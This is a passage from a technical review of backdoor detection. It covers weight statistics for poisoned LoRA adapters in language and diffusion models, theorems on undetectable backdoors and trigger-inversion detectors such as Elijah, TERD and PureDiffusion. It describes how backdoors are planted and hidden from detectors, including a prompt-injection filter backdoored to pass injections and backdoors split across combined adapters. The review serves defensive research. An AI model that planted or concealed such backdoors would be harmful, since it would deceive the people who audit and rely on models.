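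A backdoor could plausibly affect how concentrated the weight update is or how large it is. It links one trigger to one response, and a rule that simple may need only a few pieces, which would concentrate the update. But the model has to learn this rule in addition to its normal task, which may take a larger update overall.

The auditor should compute these statistics on the product BA rather than on A or B alone, because multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 changes the values in both matrices but not the model's behaviour. For the same reason, the calculation should include the scaling factor that the adapter's settings apply to BA when a user loads the adapter.

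### A classifier trained on spectral statistics

Two studies from 2026 test weight statistics on backdoored adapters for language models. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each adapter changed the four attention projections (query, key, value and output) of a single layer, the 21st.

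They computed five numbers from each of the four updates: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis. Kurtosis is high when a few entries of the matrix are far larger than the rest. To save computation, they reduced each update to a 16 by 16 matrix with the same non-zero singular values. They then combined the 20 numbers into a suspicion score using logistic regression, a simple method that learns a weight for each input.

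For each model, the researchers calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The clean ones came from eight datasets, covering tasks such as following instructions, arithmetic and programming. The poisoned ones were split evenly between two triggers, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", with poisoning rates of 1, 3 and 5 per cent. The researchers trained the detector on four fifths of these adapters and used the rest to set the threshold, which they placed between the highest clean score and the lowest poisoned one.

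They then tested the detector on 100 held-out adapters, 50 clean and 50 poisoned. It classified all 100 correctly for each of the three models. With no errors among 50 clean adapters, the true false positive rate for a model could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The test was also easier than the task a sharing site would face. The held-out adapters were trained on new samples of data, but the poisoned ones had the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as in calibration, and the clean ones came from four of the eight calibration datasets. The result therefore shows that the detector works on new examples of the attacks used in calibration, but not whether it would detect a different trigger or a different kind of target.

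The detector may also have achieved its perfect score partly by recognising which tasks the adapters were trained on. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets used to train the clean adapters but describe the poisoned ones only by trigger and poisoning rate, so the poisoned adapters could have come from a narrower range of tasks.

In a separate comparison of 2,104 adapters, the base model affected the statistics far more than poisoning did, so each new base model needs its own labelled calibration set. How well clean and poisoned adapters separated also depended on the layer. On a combined measure of separation, scaled from 0 to 1 over the settings tested, layer 9 scored 0.07 and layer 21 scored 0.79.

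They also tried to read the attacker's payload directly from the weights. For the Llama adapters, they took the strongest output direction of one update and listed the 20 vocabulary items it favoured most. They recorded the position of the first item related to "HACK", part of the planted response, or 21 if there was none. The average position was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.35 at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent and 4.75 at 5 per cent. The payload could therefore be read from the adapters poisoned at 5 per cent but almost never from those poisoned at 1 per cent, although the classifier caught both.

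### A detector that uses only norms

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied a narrower case in more detail. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels a user's text as harmless or as a prompt injection, an attempt to insert unauthorized instructions into an AI system. The trigger, a citation of an internet standard, made the filter label an injection as harmless.

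All adapters in the main comparison had rank 16 and the same learning rate, and were trained for 200 steps on 546 clean examples. They changed seven matrices in each of 28 layers, 196 in all. Four adapters were clean, with different random seeds. The other 30 were each trained on an additional 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The average attack success rate rose from 31 per cent with 15 poisoned examples to 94 per cent with 24.

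Lelle computed 19 summary statistics for each adapter. The best one, the standard deviation of the size-normalised norm across the 196 matrices, perfectly separated clean adapters from poisoned ones. It ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) for the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for the poisoned ones. Computing it took under a second per adapter on an ordinary processor.

The lowest poisoned value is only 1 per cent above the highest clean one. Lelle describes this gap as about ten times the spread of the clean values, but on the published ranges it is about a third of that spread. Lelle also chose the best statistic and set the threshold on the same 34 adapters, without a held-out test. Four clean adapters are too few to set a threshold. A fifth from the same process would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four, in which case the detector would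 flag it.

Lelle repeated the experiment on other models, and the result did not carry over:

- On Qwen 2.5 7B, with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUROC of the same statistic fell from 1.000 to 0.645. The best of the 19 statistics reached 0.697 and caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.
- On Llama 3.2 1B, with three clean and three poisoned adapters, the AUROC was 0.556. Four other statistics separated the groups perfectly, including the average norm. With groups this small, a useless statistic would do so one time in ten, counting either direction.

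The failure on the 7B model was mostly due to random initialisation. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations on the 1.5B model. Yet the backdoor was more reliable on the 7B model, where 15 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 96 per cent, compared with 31 per cent on the 1.5B model. A larger model may need a smaller change in its weights to learn the same rule, which would make the more reliable backdoor harder to detect.

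Lelle also ran the adapters on a set of probe texts. This test did transfer to both models with the same thresholds, but it depended on including texts similar to the trigger.

### Why the studies disagree about norms

The table gives the AUROC of individual statistics for separating clean from poisoned adapters. The first three columns of figures come from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, who averaged over the four projections and counted whichever direction worked better. The last three come from Lelle.

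| Statistic | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Gemma 2B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Spread of norms across matrices | – | – | – | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Share of the largest singular value | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 | – | – | – |
| Participation ratio | – | – | – | 0.775 | 0.579 | 0.778 |
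| Kurtosis | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 | – | – | – |

Some of Lelle's results fit the idea that a backdoor concentrates the update in a few directions, although Lelle concludes that the data decisively reject it. On Qwen 1.5B, entropy was lower in the poisoned adapters, as expected if the update is concentrated, and it was about as informative as in the other study. Its AUROC reached 0.917 when Lelle averaged it over only the matrices outside the attention layers. Some of Lelle's concentration measures scored close to chance, between 0.52 and 0.64.

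The studies disagree mainly about norms, probably because they chose different clean adapters. Lelle trained all the adapters on the same task, with the same examples and settings, so little apart from poisoning and the random seed could change the norm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used eight datasets, and the differences between them may have changed the norm more than poisoning did. A sharing site hosts adapters for thousands of purposes, so it is closer to the second situation, where the norm is almost useless by itself.

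The largest changes can also mislead an auditor about where the backdoor is. In Lelle's poisoned adapters, the gate projection matrix grew most, by 2.9 per cent on average. Lelle then ran one poisoned adapter and replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the gate projection's output in four neighbouring layers cut the attack success rate from 73 to 10 per cent. Doing the same for the down projection, which had grown by only 1.9 per cent, cut it to 3 per cent.

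### From language models to diffusion models

A limited search found no weight-only backdoor detector for adapters of the image generators Stable Diffusion, SDXL or FLUX, though one may exist. Published detectors for diffusion models generally examine inputs or behaviour instead. For example, *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) checks whether the model's noise estimates are consistent over time.

The closest work is *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which screens adapters for signs of training on child sexual abuse material. Generating images to test such an adapter could produce illegal material, so the method infers the training subject from the weights alone. The paper also cites 2024 work that used adapter weights to find adapters with a similar artistic style. Subject and style therefore leave detectable traces in diffusion weights. This is encouraging for weight inspection,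 but a statistic computed from the weights may reflect what an adapter depicts rather than a hidden trigger.

Research on attacks has moved faster. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) presents backdoored text-to-image adapters that pass as benign. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), published at the NDSS security conference in 2026, also presents an attack. It compares its method with three simpler ones: training an adapter from scratch on poisoned data, adding a poisoned adapter's weights to a clean one's, and fine-tuning a downloaded adapter on poisoned data. These methods could leave different spectra, so calibrating a detector on only one does not show that it catches the others.

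*LoRango* (2026) describes hidden behaviour that appears only when a user loads two adapters together. Inspecting each file separately may then miss it, because the behaviour depends on the sum:

ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The singular values of individual adapters do not determine those of their sum, so the auditor has to compute the sum's singular values for each combination. A collection of 1,000 adapters contains 499,500 pairs.

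The language-model statistics may also not transfer to diffusion models, because many benign diffusion adapters already resemble backdoors. People train them on a few dozen pictures of one character or style and choose a rare word to prompt for it, so the adapter links one unusual input to one narrow kind of output. If a concentrated update is a sign of such a link, it may be just as common in benign adapters as in backdoored ones. Both *LoRango* and *When LoRA Betrays* cite an earlier attack paper, *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, whose title also connects personalization with backdoors.

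How much a backdoor changes the weights may also depend on its target. The language-model backdoors produced a fixed phrase or flipped a label. A diffusion backdoor that reproduces an entire picture could require larger changes in many layers, while one that only swaps one object for another could require very little change. Results on language models do not show which statistic would change in either case.

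EvilEdit is a more promising case, since it can leave a rank-one difference from the clean base. Such a difference has an entropy of 0 and a participation ratio of 1, which ordinary full fine-tuning is unlikely to produce. In the simplest form of the edit, the algebra also implies that the difference's input direction v is the trigger's text embedding, so an auditor could compare v with the embeddings of candidate phrases and perhaps identify the trigger. This method is untested, and further training or the constraint that protects other words would blur the signal. Legitimate tools for removing unwanted concepts edit the same matrices, so a low-rank difference justifies a closer look but does not prove an attack.

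### What else changes the statistics

A backdoor has a small effect compared with ordinary training choices. In Lelle's experiments on the 1.5B model, poisoning raised the spread of norms by about 4 per cent on average, while doubling the rank from 16 to 32 raised it by about 20 per cent in clean adapters. The threshold set on rank-16 adapters therefore caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every adapter, clean or poisoned, at rank 32. The statistic still separated clean from poisoned adapters within each rank, so an auditor can read the rank from the adapter's settings and calibrate the threshold for that rank.

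Other choices are harder to correct for because the file may not record them. A higher learning rate or more training steps usually produces a larger update, and a difference of a few per cent would be enough to hide the gap that Lelle measured with both held constant. The amount of data has an indirect effect. More images mean more steps if the number of passes through the dataset is fixed. If the number of steps is fixed instead, the model trains on each image in a smaller dataset more often and may memorise it.

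Differences in subject matter could be the largest problem for diffusion adapters. An adapter that teaches a model an unfamiliar type of medical image has to change the model more than one that makes colours slightly warmer. An auditor who used a single threshold on the norm would therefore tend to flag the medical adapter whether or not anyone had poisoned it.

For full checkpoints, the auditor also needs the right base model. Many shared checkpoints are blends of other checkpoints, and their descriptions may be incomplete. If the auditor subtracts the wrong base, the difference will include all the benign training that separates the two models. Even with the right base, if the files store numbers at different precision, rounding can add a small change to every entry.

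Without a base model for comparison, the auditor can analyse only the complete matrix W, in which the original weights are so much larger than the update that they hide it. Suppose the original matrix has a norm of 100 and the update has a norm of 1 and is orthogonal to it. The norm of the sum is √(100² + 1²), or about 100.005, so the update changes the norm by only about 0.005 per cent. Lelle notes the same problem for adapters already merged into a base model.

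A convincing test on diffusion models would control for these differences. Researchers could train clean and poisoned adapters in pairs, with the same base, rank, learning rate, number of steps, pictures and random seed, so that only the poison differs within a pair. They would then need to test the detector on subjects, triggers and settings not used in calibration. Without this second step, even 100 per cent accuracy would be little evidence that the detector works on adapters from strangers. Detection is easier for a server that combines updates from many participants in one training run, because those updates at least start from the same weights.

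### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

Neither adapter study tested an attacker who knew the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could spread the update over more directions or matrices, though this might make the backdoor less reliable. Theoretical computer scientists have studied the limits of such evasion, and some have proved that certain backdoors escape every test in a given class.

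The proofs imagine a game. A coin toss decides whether the auditor receives a clean model or a backdoored one, and the auditor guesses which it is. The auditor's advantage is the gap between two rates:

advantage = | detection rate − false positive rate |

An advantage of 0 means that the auditor does no better than chance, and 1 means that the auditor is always right. In the white-box version of the game, which corresponds to weight inspection, the auditor sees all the weights. In the black-box version, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

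A backdoor is computationally undetectable if the advantage of every efficient algorithm shrinks towards zero as the size of the problem grows, measured by the size of the model or in some other way. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. An algorithm with unlimited time might still detect the backdoor.

Statistical undetectability is stronger because it requires the clean and backdoored models to have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computation does not help a detector. Total variation distance measures how close the two distributions are, and it equals the largest advantage that any test could achieve. If this distance is 0.05, a detector that flags 1 per cent of clean models can flag at most 6 per cent of backdoored ones.

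Both definitions depend on what counts as a clean model. The set of clean models used in a proof can differ from the models people publish, and the results below depend a good deal on which set is chosen.

### Three results

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any method of training a neural network classifier, if the makers obfuscate the model before release, there is a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with all the weights. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code is very hard to understand. The paper also extends the approach to language models using steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

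The theorem assumes that two things exist: one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of obfuscation for which cryptographers have candidate constructions. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The clean models in the game are also obfuscated, which is why the weights don't reveal whether a model has a backdoor. Ordinary checkpoints are not obfuscated, so the theorem does not apply to them.

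Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closer to models that people use. Their theorem covers pretrained image classifiers that end in a fixed number of fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output. It rests on the difficulty of a problem called sparse PCA detection. The solver receives t random vectors of length d and must decide which of two distributions they came from:

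N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

In the first case the vectors are pure noise, while in the second they vary slightly more along a hidden direction v that has only k non-zero entries. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can tell the two cases apart when k is at most about √d and the strength θ of this extra variation grows more slowly than k√(log d / t).

Choudhary and colleagues prove that if this is right, no efficient algorithm can distinguish their backdoored classifier from a clean reference with an advantage that stays above zero as the layers get wider. The theorem gives no bound for a layer of a particular width. The proof also requires the original classifier to make most of its decisions by a clear margin.

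The clean reference is the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must accept it, since the noise barely changes the classifier's decisions. That is reasonable if the detector has to be right about every model. But honest publishers rarely add such noise to a finished classifier, so an auditor who has the original could reject any copy with unexplained noise and would seldom reject an honest one.

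The experiments also show that the limit may be far from practical sizes. For a ResNet-18 classifier on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the noisy reference averaged 94.3 per cent accuracy and the backdoored model 85.2 per cent. An auditor who knew the expected accuracy could often have told them apart by testing them on labelled images. The difference was much smaller for vision transformers, at most 1.4 percentage points across three datasets.

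*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves statistical undetectability, but for a more restricted class of networks. The first layer must be a random Gaussian matrix that reduces the input from n numbers to m and stays fixed during training. The later layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning they neither stretch nor shrink distances beyond fixed limits. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

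For any efficient training method that meets these conditions, they prove that a dishonest version can produce models within a total variation distance of about √(m/n) of the honest ones, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this distance would be about 0.1. The dishonest trainer also receives a secret vector z, which can be added to any input to produce a possibly very different input with almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find pairs of such inputs whose outputs are as close.

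The trainer can make the model treat two different inputs alike but cannot use z to make it produce a chosen target, so this ability differs from what this report has called a backdoor. Honestly trained models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing one of these pairs, which explains how the weights can look the same in both cases.

| | Networks covered | Main assumptions | Who cannot detect the backdoor |
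|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks that their makers obfuscate after training | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Any efficient algorithm |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers ending in fully connected layers, compared with noisy copies | Sparse PCA detection is hard; decisions have a clear margin | Any efficient algorithm, in the limit of wide layers |
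| Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks with a fixed random first layer, bi-Lipschitz later layers and whole-number inputs | Cryptographic assumptions, for the claim that others cannot find equally close pairs | Any algorithm, beyond an advantage of about √(m/n) |

### What the proofs leave open

These theorems prove that an attacker who controls the weights or the randomness in training can plant certain backdoors that no test of the stated class will find. They don't show that ordinary poisoning is undetectable. Someone who only adds poisoned images to a dataset has no such control, and nothing in gradient descent requires the resulting weight changes to be undetectable. For example, poisoning left a measurable trace in the adapters that Lelle separated on the 1.5B model.

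Lelle's 19 statistics largely failed on the 7B model, but this does not show that those backdoors are undetectable in the sense of the proofs. Another statistic might work. Lelle suggests comparing each adapter with clean ones trained from several random seeds, or combining the norms of several matrices instead of using a single number.

The theorems do not cover diffusion models as people now build and share them. Stable Diffusion's checkpoints are not obfuscated. Its denoising network does not end in fully connected layers that pick a class, and its first layer is a trained convolution instead of a fixed random matrix. The network does contain many fully connected layers, including the cross-attention matrices, so a similar proof might be possible. Choudhary and colleagues say that networks without a fully connected head would need a different argument, and they do not settle whether suitable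 triggers exist for language, speech and multimodal models.

The proofs limit what an auditor can claim. If an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient test in even one realistic class of models, passing a weight inspection does not prove that a model in that class is safe. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should put more effort into methods that neutralise a backdoor without having to find it. They tried one such method, fine-tuning on a small set of clean images. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the attack success rate for ResNet-18 from 93.5 to 40.3 per cent, but the rate for the other two architectures stayed above 99 per cent.

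## Reconstructing a hidden trigger from the model

Statistics computed from the weights cannot show what a suspicious change does, but an auditor who can also run the model can search for a pattern that behaves like a trigger when added to the starting noise. This search, called trigger inversion, uses gradient descent. Because the denoising network is differentiable, the auditor can calculate how to change each pixel of a candidate pattern to bring it closer to some goal.

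Choosing what to search for is the hard part of reconstructing a trigger. Detectors for image classifiers can try each class in turn as the attacker's target. With a diffusion model, the target could be any image, so the search has to look for a property that triggers share regardless of the image they produce.

### The equation a planted trigger satisfies

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, presented the first detector of this kind for diffusion models. The auditor needs the model's weights but no training images and no knowledge of the attack. Let M(x, T) be the network's noise estimate at step T, where generation begins, and let τ be the candidate pattern, with one number for each pixel and colour channel. Elijah looks for the τ that minimises this loss:

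‖E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

E averages over draws of ordinary noise ε, and λ is a fixed number. A pattern has a low loss if adding it to the noise makes the network's average output equal to λ times the pattern.

A planted trigger r has this property because the backdoored network, as in BadDiffusion, returns the noise plus a fraction of r. The noise averages out over many draws, leaving only that fraction of r. If λ equals the fraction, the loss at τ = r is close to zero.

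Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, calculate the fraction for BadDiffusion. They require each sampling step to remove as much of the trigger as the matching forward step added, which gives:

λₜ = (1 − √αₜ) · √(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 − αₜ) = √(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 + √αₜ)

At the last step of the usual schedule, αₜ is 0.98 and ᾱₜ is almost zero, so λ is 0.50. An and colleagues had already chosen 0.5 by testing values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on some of their models and keeping the one that gave the best detection results.

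### A one-pixel example

Suppose an image has a single pixel. At step T almost nothing is left of the training image, so a clean network's best estimate of the noise is its input, M(x) = x. Adding τ to the noise raises the average output by τ, so the loss is |τ − 0.5τ|, half the size of τ.

Now suppose an attacker has planted a trigger of 8. The network still returns x for noise centred on 0, but for noise centred on 8 it returns the noise plus half the trigger, (x − 8) + 4 = x − 4. Assume that it switches between these rules at x = 4. If p is the share of draws above 4, the loss is |0.5τ − 4p|.

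| Candidate τ | Loss, clean model | Loss, backdoored model | Draws that lead to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.91 | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.91 | 98% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 100% |

Only the backdoored model has zero loss at τ = 8. Its loss is also zero at τ = 4, where half the draws follow each rule and the average happens to fit the equation, but τ = 4 is a poor trigger because it produces the target only half the time.

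Both models have a loss of zero at τ = 0. Real models also have a loss of about zero there, because their noise estimates for ordinary noise average about zero and λτ is zero. A low loss is therefore not evidence of a backdoor until the auditor has checked what the pattern does.

Elijah's loss has no term that discourages τ = 0, so the method relies on starting the search far from zero. Each value in the pattern starts as a random number between 0 and 1, which for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives a distance of about 32 from the zero pattern. If the search still drifts to zero, this does no harm on a clean model, but on a backdoored model the auditor will generate ordinary images and miss the backdoor.

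### From a recovered pattern to a verdict

After the search, Elijah adds τ to 16 different draws of noise, generates an image from each, and computes two numbers. One is the uniformity score, the average distance between the images:

S = average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over all pairs i ≠ j

If τ activates a backdoor with a single target image, the 16 images are nearly identical and S is close to zero. The other number, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is high for noisy pictures. An attacker's target is usually a proper picture, whereas a clean model usually turns shifted noise into poor-quality images because it never saw such noise in training. Low values of both numbers therefore suggest a backdoor.

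The uniformity score depends heavily on how well the recovered pattern works. Sixteen images form 120 pairs. If eight of the images show the target, only 28 of those pairs match, so the score falls by only about a quarter. A backdoored model may therefore look clean if the recovered pattern works only half the time.

An and colleagues considered two kinds of auditor. The first has clean models and models backdoored by a different attack, and trains a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on their two numbers. The second has only clean models and sets a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of them. The researchers used 151 clean and 296 backdoored models in all. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

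| Attack and model | Random forest | Uniformity threshold | Total variation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 92.0 | 98.2 |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 100 | 96.4 |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VillanDiffusion, latent model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VillanDiffusion, 11 fast samplers | 100 | 100 | 98.5 |

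Score-based models are closely related to DDPM, and Stable Diffusion is a latent model. All the models in the table generate images without a prompt.

These percentages combine errors on clean and backdoored models, and An and colleagues do not report the two separately. They kept a fifth of the clean models for testing, which would be about 30, so one false alarm changes the false positive rate by about three percentage points.

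In separate tests, Elijah detected every backdoor with a trigger between 3 and 9 pixels wide, and every one with a poisoning rate between 5 and 90 per cent. The recovered pattern usually differed from the planted one. An and colleagues also briefly retrained a backdoored model so that its planted trigger stopped working, then ran the search again and found another pattern that still produced the target. A range of patterns can therefore activate the same backdoor, which makes it easier to detect but also means that blocking only the recovered pattern leaves the backdoor usable.

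### TERD: removing the guess

In *TERD*, Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) object to Elijah's fixed λ of 0.5. They put the network's share of the trigger at 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff, and regard 0.5 as a compromise. But their formula for BadDiffusion, which is the same as Truong and Le's, gives 0.50 on the usual schedule, so Elijah's value suits that attack.

The objection is stronger for TrojDiff. According to Mo and colleagues, a network backdoored with TrojDiff learns to return only the noise. Elijah's loss at the planted trigger would then be half the trigger's norm instead of zero, and it is unclear why Elijah still did so well on TrojDiff models in its own test. Truong and Le later derived a nonzero share for TrojDiff by matching it to the attack's modified sampler, so the two groups disagree about what the network returns.

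TERD avoids having to know the share. It adds the same candidate to two draws of noise, ε₁ and ε₂, to make two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and minimises:

‖(M(x₁, t) − ε₁) − (M(x₂, t) − ε₂)‖ − w‖τ‖

Each bracket contains the non-noise part of the network's output. With the planted trigger, both brackets equal the same share of r, so they cancel regardless of the share's size. The zero pattern also makes them cancel, so TERD subtracts w‖τ‖ to slightly favor larger patterns, with w = 0.00005 on CIFAR-10.

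Mo and colleagues report that the search still ends close to zero on clean models, though the loss does not guarantee this. In the one-pixel example, the clean network returns its input, so the brackets cancel for every τ and the reward would make the candidate grow without limit. A real network has not been trained on shifted noise, and its errors probably vary from draw to draw, which would push the search back towards zero.

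TERD searches for the trigger in two stages because the noisy inputs should contain a faint trace of the target image, which the auditor does not know. For the first 3,000 iterations, it uses random noise in place of the target and works only in the noisiest 1 per cent of steps, where the trace hardly matters. It then generates a rough target from the current candidate trigger in 10 sampling steps, inserts that target into the formula and refines the candidate for 1,000 more iterations.

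Both stages matter. In this report's terms, the first stage alone had a detection rate of 89 per cent but a false positive rate of 67 per cent. The second alone had rates of 78 and 0 per cent, and the two together made no errors. (Mo and colleagues count a clean model that passes as a "true positive", the reverse of the usual convention.)

#### Testing the pattern instead of the images

Elijah's uniformity score assumes that the target is a single image, so it can miss TrojDiff backdoors whose target is a whole class. TERD therefore examines the recovered pattern itself and measures how far it would move the noise away from its normal distribution, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trigger shifts the noise without changing its spread, the divergence at pixel value i is:

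dᵢ = τᵢ² / 2

TERD computes the mean and variance of these values. Suppose one pattern adds 0.25 everywhere in a 32 by 32 image, while another adds 1 only in an 8 by 8 corner. Both have a mean divergence of 0.031, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.015 for the second. A test that used only the variance would therefore miss the faint full-image pattern. Using only the mean can miss a small patch, because the unchanged pixels lower the average.

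An auditor who has examples of both clean and backdoored models can train a small network to tell them apart using each model's mean and variance. If the auditor has only clean models, TERD flags any model whose mean or variance is more than three standard deviations above the clean average.

TERD can also check individual inputs, which would help a company that lets customers supply the starting noise. It calculates whether the input x is more likely to have come from ordinary noise or from noise centred on the recovered trigger. When the spread is the same, this amounts to flagging x if:

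x · τ > ‖τ‖² / 2

The corner pattern above has a norm of 13.9. If the auditor recovered it exactly, the chance of flagging ordinary noise would be about two in a trillion. This helps explain why the check made no errors on 50,000 samples of each kind, even though the recovered triggers were not exact.

On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues tested TERD on 100 clean models and 120 backdoored models for each attack. It classified all of them correctly, whether or not it had backdoored examples to learn from. It also made no errors on the larger images of CelebA and CelebA-HQ. Zero false alarms among 100 clean models is still consistent with a false positive rate as high as about 3 per cent.

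### Diff-Cleanse: searching for repetition

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) searches directly for a pattern that makes the finished images alike, without using the equation for the network's output. It generates a batch of images with a candidate pattern, passes them through a pretrained image encoder, and adjusts the pattern to increase the average cosine similarity of the resulting vectors. The zero pattern is no longer a solution, because it leaves the images as varied as usual.

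This goal also has false solutions. Jiang and colleagues found that some patterns make even a clean model produce similar images, usually a plain colour or random noise. They exclude these by penalising images whose entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, is below 0.1 or above 8.5. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 100 to 65 per cent on BadDiffusion and from 97 to 51 per cent on VillanDiffusion. The penalty relies on the attacker's target being a recognisable picture, so a backdoor that produces a blank image might escape detection.

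After the search, the method estimates what share of the images belong to one cluster with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and flags the model if the share is at least half. This is less strict than averaging over all pairs, since a pattern that works half the time can still expose the backdoor. The encoder also places different pictures of one class close together, so the test can work when the target is a class.

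Jiang and colleagues used 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Detection accuracy was 97 per cent for VillanDiffusion with fast samplers on CIFAR-10 and 100 per cent for every other group, including TrojDiff models whose target was a class. For those TrojDiff models, the recovered triggers produced the target class 71 to 73 per cent of the time.

They also ran Elijah on the same attacks and measured how often its recovered triggers produced the target. On VillanDiffusion models trained on CelebA-HQ with fast samplers, Elijah's detection accuracy was 100 per cent, although its triggers never produced the target. Its triggers also failed every time on latent models, where its accuracy was 50 per cent. A correct verdict therefore does not show that the method has found the backdoor. An auditor who reports a verdict should also inspect images generated with the recovered trigger, because a recognisable,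 recurring picture is much stronger evidence than a score.

### PureDiffusion: using more of the process

Elijah checks its equation only at step T. PureDiffusion also applies it to later steps, which should make the search harder to satisfy with a pattern that fits by accident. It runs the sampler from noise containing the candidate τ, stops at a random step t and minimises:

E ‖M(xₜ, t) − λₜτ‖²

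The auditor can calculate λₜ, the share of the trigger that the network returns at step t, for each known attack, or measure it by planting their own trigger in a copy of the model. Truong and Le argue that λₜ is the same for every trigger because its formula depends only on the noise schedule. They suggest measuring it when the auditor cannot read the weights, but this requires permission to fine-tune a copy of the model.

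The calculation must work backwards through every step between T and t, which takes a lot of memory, so the 2024 version used only the first 10 steps of generation. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, extended this to 50. By their formula, λₜ for BadDiffusion stays at about 0.50 throughout those steps. Any improvement over Elijah on that attack must therefore come from testing the candidate at more steps rather than from a better value of λ.

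The 2025 version then refines the candidate with a second loss that, like TERD's, compares two draws of noise. The first loss alone gave triggers that worked 93 per cent of the time but were far from the planted ones, at an average distance of 29.8. The second alone gave closer triggers, at 19.3, but they worked only 73 per cent of the time. Using the first loss and then the second gave triggers that worked 93 per cent of the time, at an average distance of 18.3. Neither loss penalises the zero pattern, so PureDiffusion depends on a random start, as Elijah does, and uses Gaussian noise.

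#### Models with several targets

PureDiffusion runs two tests and flags a model if either is positive. One compares the uniformity score with the recovered trigger to the score with ordinary noise, and is positive if the ordinary score is at least five times the triggered one. The model's own variety serves as the baseline, so the auditor needs no clean models to set the threshold, but the recovered trigger must reliably produce the target. If triggered images that miss the target vary as much as ordinary ones, about 89 per cent of triggered images must show the target before the score falls by a factor of five.

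This test can also fail if the attacker has planted several targets, because the triggered images then differ. The second test covers that case by measuring the KL divergence of the recovered trigger, as TERD does, with a threshold set on clean models. It can miss a trigger that resembles ordinary noise.

On models with three targets, the image test detected 52 per cent of the backdoors and the divergence test 97 per cent. Truong and Le report that the combination detected 98 per cent, with a false positive rate of 1.1 per cent, but they give the image test alone a false positive rate of 6.8 per cent. These two false positive rates cannot both be right if they came from the same clean models, because a rule that flags a model when either test does must flag at least as many clean models as each test alone. The combined rate therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

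### Complex triggers

The earlier papers mostly used simple triggers, such as a grey box or a small stop sign. Truong and Le compared Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion on these and on harder ones, including a large stop sign and warning signs. They used 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate, in per cent.

| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
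|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, standard | 89.1 / 53.2 | 96.2 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| BadDiffusion, difficult | 25.0 / 49.9 | 11.7 / 0 | 92.6 / 0 |
| TrojDiff, standard | 43.2 / 12.8 | 92.5 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| TrojDiff, difficult | 15.9 / 17.2 | 65.5 / 0 | 98.3 / 0 |
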